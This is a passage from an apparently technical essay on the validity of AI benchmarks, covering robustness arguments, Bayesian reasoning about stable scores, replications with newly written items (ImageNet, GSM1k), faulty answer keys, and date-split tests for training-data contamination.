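Schupbach agrees that methods rarely have independent errors, but he denies that they need to. His example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Brown first studied it in 1827 in the pollen of one plant, and suspected that the unusual shape of the grains caused it. He then saw the same motion in pollen from other plants, which ruled that out. It could still have come from a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter, but he also found it in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. Each experiment was nearly identical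 to the one before, and many faults could have affected them all. The series was persuasive because each change ruled out an explanation that the earlier experiments had left open. By the early twentieth century, the remaining explanation was that invisible movements in the fluid push the particles.

On this account, a new method is worth using if we would expect the same result as before under the favoured hypothesis and a different one under a surviving rival. Other differences between the methods hardly matter. Schupbach also mentions mesosomes, which appeared as bag-shaped structures inside bacteria in early electron micrographs. Biologists established that mesosomes were artefacts when they found that their presence depended on how the sample was prepared. More pictures of differently shaped bacteria, all prepared in the same way, might have shown mesosomes every time.

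Harris's *Robustness Reexamined* (2025) accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but denies that it covers a large class of mathematical models. A result about the real world can't by itself explain why a model yields that result, because we also have to assume that the model is adequate for detecting it. Harris points out that ordinary measurement works the same way, since a scale's reading depends on both the person's weight and whether the scale works. Benchmark runs are experiments, so her objection doesn't rule out Schupbach's approach here, but her point about scales still applies. A scale that reads two kilograms too high will do so every morning, so a steady reading is very weak evidence that the scale is accurate.

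Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) report in a handbook chapter on modelling that philosophers still disagree about whether robustness in models can be evidence. Some critics think robustness always turns out to be illusory on closer inspection, though some also find failures of robustness at least as valuable as successes. For an evaluator, a failure at least points to something that differs between the splits.

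### How far a stable result should change our minds

Schupbach's condition is easy to express as a calculation. Let the capability reading be that a model's score comes from the capability alone, and the artefact reading that a shared artefact supplies a substantial part of it. By Bayes' rule, stable scores change the odds between them as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{capability}\mid\text{stable})}{P(\text{artefact}\mid\text{stable})}=\frac{P(\text{capability})}{P(\text{artefact})}\times\frac{P(\text{stable}\mid\text{capability})}{P(\text{stable}\mid\text{artefact})}$$

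Suppose a developer divides the items by topic, and the artefact is a cue that occurs in all topics. The probability of stable scores might be 0.9 under the capability reading, since chance or a difference in difficulty could still produce a gap, and 0.8 under the artefact reading. Observing stable scores would then multiply the odds in favour of the capability reading by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Someone who was 50% confident in that reading would become 53% confident.

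Suppose one of the splits has no cue. Stable scores still have a probability of 0.9 under the capability reading, but only 0.1 under the artefact reading, because a model that relied on the cue should lose points. Stable scores therefore multiply the odds of the capability reading by 9, which raises confidence in it from 50% to 90%. Matching that effect would take 19 stable comparisons between topics, even if the results were independent. They are not, because a cue that works equally well in five topics will probably work in the sixth.

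Schupbach uses a measure of how well a hypothesis $h$ explains a piece of evidence $e$, which he developed with Jan Sprenger:

$$\mathcal{E}(e,h)=\frac{P(h\mid e)-P(h\mid \neg e)}{P(h\mid e)+P(h\mid \neg e)}$$

Explanatory strength runs from −1 to 1. At even prior odds, the capability reading explains stable scores with a strength of 0.23 when both splits contain the cue and 0.80 when only one does. Schupbach's condition for a useful new method requires that this strength be close to 1 and that the rival explain the opposite result about as strongly.

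The weak comparison can still be informative if scores differ between topics. Such a gap has a probability of 0.1 if the scores reflect capability and 0.2 if they reflect a shared artefact, so finding one halves the odds on capability. A developer therefore learns more from a gap than from the stable scores the test usually produces.

Evaluators have to judge these probabilities, because nobody can look up how often a given kind of artefact persists across a given split. The important one is the probability that scores would stay stable if an artefact explained them. Evaluators can estimate it by asking whether the split changes how much the artefact contributes to the scores. For example, the source comparison by Wu and colleagues would change the contribution of memorised benchmark items but not that of a bias in the judges.

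A split that removes one artefact leaves the others in place. Suppose we start with a 40% probability that capability explains a score, and 20% each for leaked items, a biased judge and practice on exam-style questions. We then run three tests, each targeting a different artefact. Assume the score has a 10% chance of staying stable in a test if the targeted artefact explains it, and a 90% chance under any other explanation. Assume also that the test results are independent given the explanation.

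| Evidence so far | Capability | Leaked items | Biased judge | Exam style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Stable on new items that could not have leaked | 49% | 3% | 24% | 24% |
| Also stable with an unrelated judge | 62% | 3% | 3% | 31% |
| Also stable when the items look like ordinary requests | 86% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding. The first test nearly rules out the leak but raises confidence in the capability by only nine points, because the other two artefacts predict stability just as well. If the developer had instead run the new-item test three times, confidence in the capability would not have risen above 50%. The table also overstates the probability of the capability, because it includes only known artefacts. An unknown artefact that passed all three tests would become more probable along with the capability.

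### What stability contributes on two views of validity

Psychometricians disagree about what validity is, and what a stable score can contribute to it depends on the definition. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed the causal definition that Stanford AIMS Lab uses, in which the attribute must exist and cause the variation in results. Under this definition, validity is a fact about the test, whether or not anybody has evidence for it.

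On this view, equal scores across splits are not part of what makes a benchmark valid, but they can be evidence about what causes the scores. They are good evidence only if the split removes or changes some other possible cause. In the cue example, A scores higher than B because it exploits the cue, so the difference does not reflect the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, however many splits show the same result.

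The definition is less clear about partial causes. If A became able to solve 60% of the items instead of 50%, its score would rise from 70% to 76%, so capability causes some of the variation in scores. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests testing for causation by intervening on a capability, for example through further training, and checking whether scores change. Here that experiment would show causation despite the cue, so the evaluator would also have to intervene on the cue.

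Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, doubts that the causal definition suits language models. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers have located internal mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, but nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole. He prefers the approach of Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who in 1955 defined a construct by its place in a network of relations to other constructs and to observable results. Under this approach, reasoning scores should relate to other scores, such as those for memory, as the theory predicts. Stable scores across splits would support only a small part of such a network. Freiesleben acknowledges that the best-developed networks describe human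 abilities and may not hold for language models.

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane treat validity as a property of how a score is interpreted. The developer has to state what the score is meant to show, list the assumptions this requires, and provide evidence for and against each one. If the evidence for an assumption is weak, the developer narrows the claim. Freiesleben objects that this argument-based approach does little to clarify what a complex construct such as reasoning is. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt it for benchmarks but regard it as complementary to the causal view, since the causal view concerns what validity is and the argument-based view concerns how we can learn about it.

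Freiesleben and Zezulka quote Kane's remark that generalizability is necessary for "almost all test score interpretations", because almost all of them go beyond the answers the test-taker gave. Equal scores on two splits support one such generalization, that A will get about 70% on further items made in the same way. That prediction is correct even though 20 of the 70 points come from the cue, because the new items will contain the cue too. The claim that A can solve 70% of such problems also assumes that the items contain no usable cue, and the equal scores provide almost no evidence for that assumption. On Kane's approach, the developer would have to test the model without the cue or make only the narrower claim.

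## Replications with newly written items

To test whether a score depends on particular items, researchers can write new ones. In a replication, they follow the original procedure for writing items as closely as they can, run the same models on the old and new items, and compare the models' scores and rankings. This differs from translating a benchmark, which keeps the old questions, and from splitting items at a training cutoff, which uses existing ones. If the new items stay private, no model can have memorised their answers, so a model that relied on memory should score lower on the new ones.

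Scores may also fall because the new items are harder or because one of the answer keys contains errors. Even without contamination, a model can be overfitted to the old items if its developers kept whichever version happened to do best on them. Researchers can't tell these causes apart by testing only one model, but each cause should produce a different pattern across many models.

| Cause | What happens when new items replace the old ones |
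|---|---|
| New items are harder | Every model loses points, by a similar amount on an ability scale |
| Overfitting to the old items | Only the models that overfitted lose points |
| Errors in the old key | Models that work out the right answers gain points; models that memorised the key don't |
| Errors in the new key | Every model loses points, and the strongest lose most |

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

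Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, replicated the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two photograph collections that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. They drew 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, and gave annotators the original instructions. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

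They split each drop into three parts. If $A_S$ is a model's accuracy on the old test set, $A_{S'}$ its accuracy on the new one, and $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$ its accuracy on the unlimited supplies of images behind them, then

$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'})$$

The gap between scores on the old and new test images comes from overfitting, a difference in difficulty, and chance, which accounts for about one point either way with 10,000 images. To separate the first two, Recht and colleagues reasoned that later models came after more years of tuning on the same test images. If tuning explained the high scores, the later models' lead should have shrunk on the new images. It grew instead, with each extra point on the old test set corresponding to 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

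This doesn't necessarily mean that better models cope better with new images, because percentages shrink differences near the top of the scale, as they did in the Rasch example. Recht and colleagues sketch a similar statistical model, in which the chance of classifying an image correctly depends on the classifier's skill minus the image's difficulty, with a normal curve in place of Rasch's. On the corresponding probit scale, the seven CIFAR-10 models in their summary table lose between 0.42 and 0.47 units each, although their losses in percentage points run from 2.9 to 12.5. The eight ImageNet models lose between 0.31 and 0.36 units. Harder images would produce such even losses, but Recht and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting could too, if it affected every model equally.

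"Harder" here means harder for the models. When Recht and colleagues tested people on the CIFAR-10 images that were most difficult for the models, average human accuracy was about the same on old and new images.

The ImageNet images differed in how easily people recognised them. The original developers had shown candidate images to crowd workers and kept those that most workers agreed on. Recht and colleagues measured each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who select it as showing the labelled object, and built three test sets from one pool of candidates. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average when they matched ImageNet's selection frequencies, and by 3.2 points when they used only images with a frequency of at least 0.7. It rose by 2.1 points with the most-selected images. All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, so a choice that replicators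 might consider minor can move scores by 14 points.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to bias in the matched set, caused by the matching itself. About ten workers judged each image, so the measured selection frequencies were noisy. The candidate pool contained many more unclear images than ImageNet, whose developers had already removed most of theirs. Among images that eight out of ten workers selected, a candidate was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image to be an unclear one that had been selected that often by chance.

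They illustrate the bias with a formula. Suppose true frequencies follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the pool, and one with parameters $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$ in ImageNet. If $n$ workers judge each image, the matched set is a mixture in which ImageNet's distribution has the weight

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

and the unfiltered pool has the rest. With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, the pool still supplies 29% of the mixture.

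Checking the matched images against the measurements used to choose them could not have revealed this, so Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgements from 40 workers per image. The average frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for the replication, whereas in the original measurements the replication's average had been slightly higher. Reweighting the images by the new measurements cut the drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7, and correcting for the remaining noise cut it to 3.6 ± 1.5. Overfitting might explain some of the remaining drop, but so might any other difference between the two sets of images.

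### Grade-school mathematics

GSM1k, a replication of GSM8K, produced a different pattern. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems from human writers, who saw three GSM8K problems as examples and used no language models. The researchers matched the new problems to GSM8K on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, and kept the new problems private.

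Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems in almost every size and release, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same tendency less strongly. The frontier models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, scored about the same on both sets. Harder problems would have lowered every model's score, so overfitting better explains the drops in the other families. Zhang and colleagues also found that models which assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K text tended to lose more on GSM1k (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). This suggests that these models had memorised some of GSM8K, though much of the variation remains unexplained.

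A model can overfit to a benchmark and still have the ability it tests. Phi-2's score fell 6 points on the newly written problems, but it still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

The frontier models' stable scores are harder to interpret. Their developers may have kept GSM8K out of the training data, or the models may have been good enough not to need memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Memorised answers, like the cue, add little to a strong model's score. If a model can solve 95% of the problems and has memorised the answers to 40% of the old ones, it scores only 2 points lower on new problems, a drop that is hard to detect with 1,205 problems. Equal scores on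 GSM8K and GSM1k are therefore good evidence that a strong model can solve such problems, but its training data may still have contained GSM8K answers.

Two checks compared the difficulty of the old and new problems. In one, fourteen people solved 4.07 old problems on average in 15 minutes, and 4.36 new ones. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance, and the CIFAR-10 result suggests that people and models may find different things hard. In the other, two models trained on data from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets.

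GSM1k's answer key probably has fewer errors than GSM8K's. A second person solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded the problem if the two answers differed. They removed 689 of the 2,108 drafts this way, and the removed problems must have included some that were correct but difficult. Some models, notably the Claude family, scored higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that GSM1k is slightly easier. If so, the score drops in the other families understate how much those models had overfitted.

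All of these models were available by July 2024, so GSM1k doesn't show whether later frontier models are equally unaffected. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some recent base models (models before fine-tuning) reproduce complete test questions and reference answers across 20 benchmarks. Giving them no credit for the leaked items lowers some scores substantially and changes the ranking. However, a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised, so a zero for every leaked item can be too harsh, as Phi-2 shows. Running the same models on new private items would directly measure any drop in their scores.

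### What a faulty key does to the comparison

Errors in a benchmark's answer key affect models unequally when some models have memorised the key. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, each with hidden tests that check whether a model's fix works. People had screened the problems for faulty tests, but OpenAI announced in February 2026 that many remained. According to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

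Suppose the tests for 16% of the old items reject every solution except the reference one. Model A can solve 80% of the items and has memorised none of the reference solutions. Model B can solve 60% and has memorised the reference solutions to 40%. If ability, memorisation and test faults are unrelated, the expected scores are as follows.

| | Old items, correct tests | Old items, faulty tests | New items, correct tests |
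|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 67% | 80% |
| Model B | 76% | 70% | 60% |

The faulty tests put B ahead on the old items, because they penalise A's working solutions but accept B's memorised ones. In a replication with correct tests, A gains 13 points and B loses 10. A researcher who reported only the average change across models would find a rise of about one point and might conclude that the old benchmark was sound. (Real faulty tests accept some alternative solutions, so the effect would usually be smaller.)

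Corrections also complicate comparisons over time. FrontierMath is a set of research-level problems written by mathematicians, and its publisher, Epoch AI, released a corrected version in June 2026. The update, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, though not every error necessarily made an answer wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites Epoch AI's scores of 98% for GPT-6 Astra and 88% for Claude Fable 5.1 on the revised Tier 4, and rightly describes it as a different test set. The difference between Astra's score and an older model's score on the original version combines any improvement in mathematical ability with the effect of the corrections. Evaluators can separate the two by running the older model on the corrected problems.

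### Items that language models write or retrieve

Writing problems by hand is expensive, so some researchers have language models write them. *YourBench* (2025) describes software that generates questions from documents. Its developers used a few Wikipedia pages per subject to rebuild seven subjects of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and ran eight models on the old and new questions. Across the 56 model-subject pairs, old and new scores correlate at 0.38. But the models' average scores over the seven subjects correlate at 0.96, and the order of the models is identical.

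Averaging across subjects mainly hides changes in how hard each subject's questions are, rather than changes in how the models compare. In social science, the models' average falls from 83% on the old questions to 48% on the new ones, while in virology it rises from 51% to 58%. Such shifts sharply lower a correlation that pools all the subjects, even if the models rank in the same order within every subject. Within individual subjects, the correlation across the eight models is 0.93 in astronomy, 0.99 in social science, 0.87 in virology and 0.97 in world religions. In the notation $s_{mk}=a_m+b_k+c_{mk}$, the pooled correlation is low mainly because the subject terms $b_k$ changed, and these cancel when we compare the models' averages.

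Averaging also dilutes real disagreements about models (the $c_{mk}$ terms). Llama3 70B leads Llama3 8B by 20 points on the old astronomy questions, but they tie at 72% on the new ones. The new scores have standard errors of about 5 points, so chance may explain part of the change. The change would still matter to a user choosing a model for astronomy, but only a seventh of it shows up in the overall average.

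The identical order is also unsurprising for most of the eight models. They range from Llama2 7B, released in 2023, to models ten times larger and a year newer, and almost any test of knowledge would put most of them in the same order. Luck alone is not a plausible explanation, since eight models have 40,320 possible orders, but the agreement did need some luck where two models are close. For example, averaged over the new subject scores, Qwen1 72B leads Qwen2.5 7B by 69.6% to 69.3%, with a standard error of about one point on each.

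Results are much worse in a harder version of the task. In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build cheap substitutes for SWE-bench Verified and for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each agent received the reference scores of seven models and had up to 16 hours to revise its tasks and marking to reproduce the models' ranking. Zhu and colleagues then collected new answers from those seven models and from three others that the agent had not seen.

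The ten resulting benchmarks, each with 40 to 65 tasks, put between 41% and 69% of model pairs in the reference order. Half of them scored below 50%, the result expected from random guessing. Ties counted as errors, which lowered the results of benchmarks that gave models equal scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute for SWE-bench Verified ordered 14 of 20 pairs correctly among the seven known models but only 3 of the 22 pairs that involved a new one, apparently because it was fitted to the models it was built on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's substitute came within 3 points of the reference scores on average but ordered only 43% of pairs correctly, so a real benchmark, like the invented benchmark Y, can closely match the reference scores and still rank models incorrectly.

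The agents designed their own, cheaper tasks, so these were not strict replications. The poor agreement may mean that the new tasks measure something else, or that 50 tasks are too few to distinguish models of similar ability. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, the reference benchmark, may also contribute.

Existing items don't always preserve the order either. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) present a search tool of the same name that finds items about a given topic or skill among some 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites. They ranked eight models on the retrieved items and on a dedicated test set made for the same purpose. They used only topics for which human reviewers had judged the retrieved items at least partially relevant on average. Because chance alone lowers agreement between small sets, they also measured how well equally small samples from the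 dedicated test set reproduced the full set's ranking.

For some topics, the retrieved items preserved the ranking about as well as such a sample, but for others they reversed it. For example, the models that did best on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism were among the worst at completing passages on the subject. Diddee and colleagues attribute the reversals to changes in format or marking, different ideas of what the skill includes, and a shift from recalling a concept to applying it. Two sets of items can therefore cover the same topic and satisfy human reviewers but measure different abilities.

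### When old and new items share a recipe

The more closely replicators copy the way the original items were written, the more confidently they can attribute a drop in scores to overfitting, but the more artefacts the two sets will share. GSM1k's writers imitated sample problems from GSM8K, used only basic arithmetic, and made every answer a positive whole number. Zhang and colleagues then gave the models the same five-example prompts for both sets and took the last number in each response as the answer. They varied the prompts and checked some answers by hand without finding major changes, so the prompts and the marking are unlikely to explain the results. They couldn't test the effect of the problems' style in the same way, because changing it would have made the two sets less comparable.

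Suppose that nearly every number in a GSM8K problem is needed for its solution. A model could then gain points by combining all the numbers in a plausible way, without understanding the problem. Writers who imitate GSM8K would probably produce problems with the same property, and the model would score as well on them as on the originals. Equal scores would show that it hadn't relied on memorised answers, but it might still fail when a problem included an irrelevant price or distance.

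## Splits by collection time

GSM1k's developers had to commission more than a thousand new problems. Splitting existing items by date is cheaper. A model cannot have memorised an item first published after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends, so evaluators compare its scores on items from before and after that date. They usually read a lower score on the later items as a sign of contamination. If the score doesn't fall, they conclude that memorised answers don't explain the model's performance.

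Let $b$ again be the ease of each split, and let $\mu_m$ be the number of points that model $m$ gains from memory on items published before its cutoff. Apart from chance,

$$s_{m,\text{after}}-s_{m,\text{before}}=(b_{\text{after}}-b_{\text{before}})-\mu_m$$

An evaluator who infers from a flat score that $\mu_m$ is zero has to assume that later items are as hard as earlier ones. If later items are five points easier, the difference can offset a five-point gain from memory on the earlier ones. The evaluator also has to know the training cutoff. If the training data runs later than the developer says and already contains half of the "new" items, the expected fall is only half as large. Finally, memory has to help in answering the items. A model trained on every source document may still gain nothing on questions that require a long calculation, so its score can be flat.

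Evaluators can check the assumption about difficulty by comparing models with different training cutoffs. In an invented example, items become five points easier each year, and memorization adds five points on items from before a model's cutoff.

| Items published in | Model E (cutoff end of 2023) | Model L (cutoff end of 2024) | L's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
| 2024 | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
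| 2025 | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

L's lead over E grows by five points in 2024, the only year whose items L could have memorised and E could not, so L may have memorised some of them. A change in item difficulty would not explain the larger lead if it affected both models equally. Comparing each model's scores before and after its own cutoff shows no sign of memorisation, because both models score 2.5 points higher after it.

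### When the test changes too

A comparison over time can go wrong even if the questions stay the same. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tracks the achievement of American pupils. Its 1986 results suggested that reading had become much worse among 9- and 17-year-olds in only two years, but slightly better among 13-year-olds. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but they could not rule out an effect of changes to the assessment, or estimate from the existing data how large that effect was.

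A review panel mostly blamed changes in the test's design for the drop in NAEP reading scores between 1984 and 1986, according to Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*. Pupils took the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and answered more background questions, which may have lowered the scores of weaker readers. The panel also suspected that the 1984 average for 17-year-olds was too high, because school reforms had temporarily led more pupils to drop out. Panel member Jeanne Chall, a reading researcher, argued that the decline was real and pointed to a shift away from phonics. The panel's chairman replied that curricula don't change that fast.

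NAEP tested pupils again in 1988 to check whether the 1986 results were genuine. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) concluded in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* that reading had declined slightly at all three ages by 1986 and had recovered by 1988. The large drops in the 1986 results probably arose because the 1986 test put the 1984 questions in a different context. *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) quotes the report's advice: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP still withheld the 1986 results because nobody fully understood them.

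Evaluators who split a benchmark by date can't follow this advice literally, because the items always change.

Two parts of one benchmark can differ enough to make a test for exposure give wrong results, even if they were collected at the same time. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) evaluated three methods for detecting whether a model had trained on a dataset. One of them, LLM Dataset Inference, measures signs of familiarity, such as the probability the model assigns to each text, and tests whether they are stronger on a suspect set than on a reference set the model has never seen. This method was right in 28 of 32 cases on samples from a large text collection whose training and held-out parts were similar.

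Zarzecki and colleagues then tested it on OLMo 2, a model whose developers disclose its training data. It correctly flagged the training split of GSM8K. But at all three model sizes it also flagged the training splits of MMLU and of DROP, a reading benchmark, although OLMo 2 had not been trained on either. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the method detected differences in difficulty, style or construction between the training and test splits, rather than the model's familiarity with the training split. Across all three methods, only 201 of 335 results were correct. Contest problems from different years can differ in the same ways, so a fall in scores after a cutoff doesn't prove contamination either.

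### Questions written from dated papers

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, studied how item writing affects a date split. They started with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from these papers into questions with a single answer that takes more than five steps to reach. One question is how far along a bounded, steadily rising or falling sequence you have to look to find a stretch of a given length where the terms barely change. GPT-4.1 removed trivial and duplicate questions, and monthly quotas kept the number of questions roughly even over time. People then rejected 47 of the remaining 1,690 questions, leaving 1,643.

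Eight models from four developers answered them. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost after its stated cutoff.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | −3.5 | +4.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | −5.2 | +0.4 |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | +1.6 | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | +2.8 | +4.4 |
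| Gemini-2.0-Flash | August 2024 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Llama-4-Scout | August 2024 | +4.1 | +2.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | January 2025 | +3.1 | +5.9 |

On average, scores rose by 2.19 points after the cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 3.78. Memory cannot explain a rise, since it helps only with earlier items. Zhang, Dev and colleagues call the rise an open puzzle and suggest that the growing number of papers may include more trivial ones, which lead to easier questions. The table gives this some support, since the three models with cutoffs in 2023 gained 0.1 points on average and the other five gained 3.5, as we would expect if the questions became easier late in the period. If they did, the assumption of equal difficulty fails, and the easier later questions could be hiding a gain from memory on the earlier ones.

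The confidence interval is also too narrow, because it treats the 16 results as independent. All eight models answered the same questions, so a few unusually easy questions in 2025 would raise most of the results together. If the models had the same cutoff and got exactly the same questions right, the eight results in each domain would give no more information than one. The models also come in pairs from the same developer, and the two models in each pair probably share training data.

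Each domain has about 30 questions a month, so a single result in the table has a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points. The standard error of the average is between about 0.9 points, if all 16 results are independent, and about 2.5 points, if they are only as informative as two independent ones. With the larger figure, the interval would run from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 7. The data therefore don't establish that scores rose, but they make a large average fall unlikely.

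### Fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers

To test whether question style mattered, Zhang, Dev and colleagues had o4-mini blank out five meaningful terms in each paper's abstract. A model that had memorised the abstract could fill them in. The team first used the papers behind RealMath, an earlier benchmark whose model-written questions had shown no fall in scores after the cutoff. On the fill-in questions, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 33.9% before the cutoff to 30.0% after it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 45.1% to 41.5%, and Llama-3.1-405B's from 48.1% to 42.9%.

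On 400 of the study's own papers, scores fell by only 0.7 points for o4-mini, 1.5 for Llama-4-Scout and 2.3 for Gemini-2.0-Flash. With 2,000 blanks, each of these differences has a standard error of at least 2 points, so chance could explain all three. Many blanks are also poor tests of memory. In one abstract, the missing word in "the [blank] Schur process" is "symplectic", but the full phrase appears two sentences later, so a model can fill the blank without having seen the paper.

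The same three models scored about 3 points higher on calculation questions from after the cutoff than on earlier ones, but 1 or 2 points lower on fill-in-the-blank questions, a difference of roughly 3 to 6 points per model. If later papers are simply easier, scores should rise on both kinds of question, so this difference is better evidence for an effect of question style than either result alone. However, its standard error is about 3 points for each model.

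*Test of Time* also reports two experiments that rewrite existing questions. One uses LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming-contest problems on which earlier work had found clear falls in scores after the cutoff. o4-mini reworded 400 of the problems, published between May 2023 and March 2024, for example by turning an array of numbers into a list of weights. It changed the test cases to match but kept the method of solution. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a fall on the original problems but showed no clear fall on the reworded ones. The paper presents this result as a graph and doesn't give the average gap before or after rewriting. Two other models from the earlier work were no longer available to test.

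The other experiment used multiple-choice questions about dated news events from Wikipedia. o4-mini rephrased the questions but left the options and answers alone.

| Model | Change after cutoff, original wording | Change after cutoff, rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −2.65 points | −0.62 points |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 points | +2.81 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.59 points | −4.99 points |

Rephrasing raised every result by 2 to 4 points, but GPT-4o-mini still lost 5 points. The falls with the original wording were surprisingly small, since a model cannot have learned about an event that happened after its training data ended. The questions are therefore weak tests of memory, either because the options made many answers easy to guess or because the models retained little about the earlier events.

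### What a flat curve might mean

*Test of Time* attributes the flat results to rewriting, which changes the material so much that models no longer recall it. If rewriting removed the benefit of memory, a model that has read the paper would still have to work out the answer, and its scores would be fair measures of ability. But the model might still benefit from having read the theorem, while easier questions in later months offset the gain. Rewriting would then only hide the exposure, and scores on the earlier questions would be inflated. In either case, it would be wrong to conclude from the flat curve that the model never saw the papers. Zhang, Dev and colleagues themselves say that the absence of a fall doesn't show the absence of contamination.

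LiveCodeBench is better for distinguishing these interpretations, because the reworded problems keep their solutions and therefore most of their difficulty. Suppose a model solves 50% of the older problems and 40% of the newer ones in their original wording. If rewording removes the benefit of memory, the model should solve about 40% of both reworded sets. If it solves 50% of both, the new wording has probably made the newer problems easier to understand. The gap disappears in both cases, so telling them apart requires the scores on each side of the cutoff.

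Zhang, Dev and colleagues used influence functions to look for a mechanism. These estimate how much the model's probability of giving an answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more. They chose 40 papers from the public training data of OLMo2-7B-Instruct, wrote a fill-in question and a calculation question from each, and ranked 10,000 training documents by their influence on the answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions and 17.5% of the calculation questions. It ranked in the top three for all of the fill-in questions and 25% of the calculation questions.

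This supports the idea that rewriting weakens the link to the source, but a given paper would be in the top three by chance only 0.03% of the time, so 25% still indicates a strong link. The fill-in questions also copy the abstract almost word for word, which may account for part of their higher rate. The paper describes this analysis as showing that scores on questions from contaminated papers don't fall after the cutoff, but the analysis ranked documents and did not compare scores by date. Adding known items to a model's training data would measure the benefit of exposure more directly.

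The same model, o4-mini, wrote the calculation questions for all 26 months, judged the answers and took the test. After its cutoff, it had the highest score in both domains. It may be the strongest of the eight models, or its own questions may be easier for it, or it may judge its own answers more generously. A split by date could not reveal either bias, because both would be present in every month.

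### A check that smooths out the drop

*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 322 programming-contest problems in which the program has to request hidden information while it runs. To check for contamination, the developers plotted six models' average scores on all problems released from each year onwards. The scores changed gradually, with no sudden drop, and the developers concluded that no single sharp boundary in time drives the scores.

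Averaging over all later years makes a sudden drop hard to see. Suppose a benchmark has the same number of problems from each year between 2018 and 2025, and a model solves 60% of those published up to 2023 and 40% of the later ones.

| Year | Score on that year's problems | Average from that year onwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 60% | 52% |
| 2022 | 60% | 50% |
| 2023 | 60% | 47% |
| 2024 | 40% | 40% |
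| 2025 | 40% | 40% |

The yearly scores drop by 20 points at once, but the largest step in the averages is 7 points, and it comes after several years of gradual decline. Li and colleagues also don't compare the curves with the models' training cutoffs, so their check cannot show whether scores change at those dates, as they would if the models had memorised problems. A smooth curve of this kind is therefore weak evidence against contamination. Plotting each year separately would show more, but with 322 problems over many years, the yearly scores would be noisy.

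### Leaks that survive a date split

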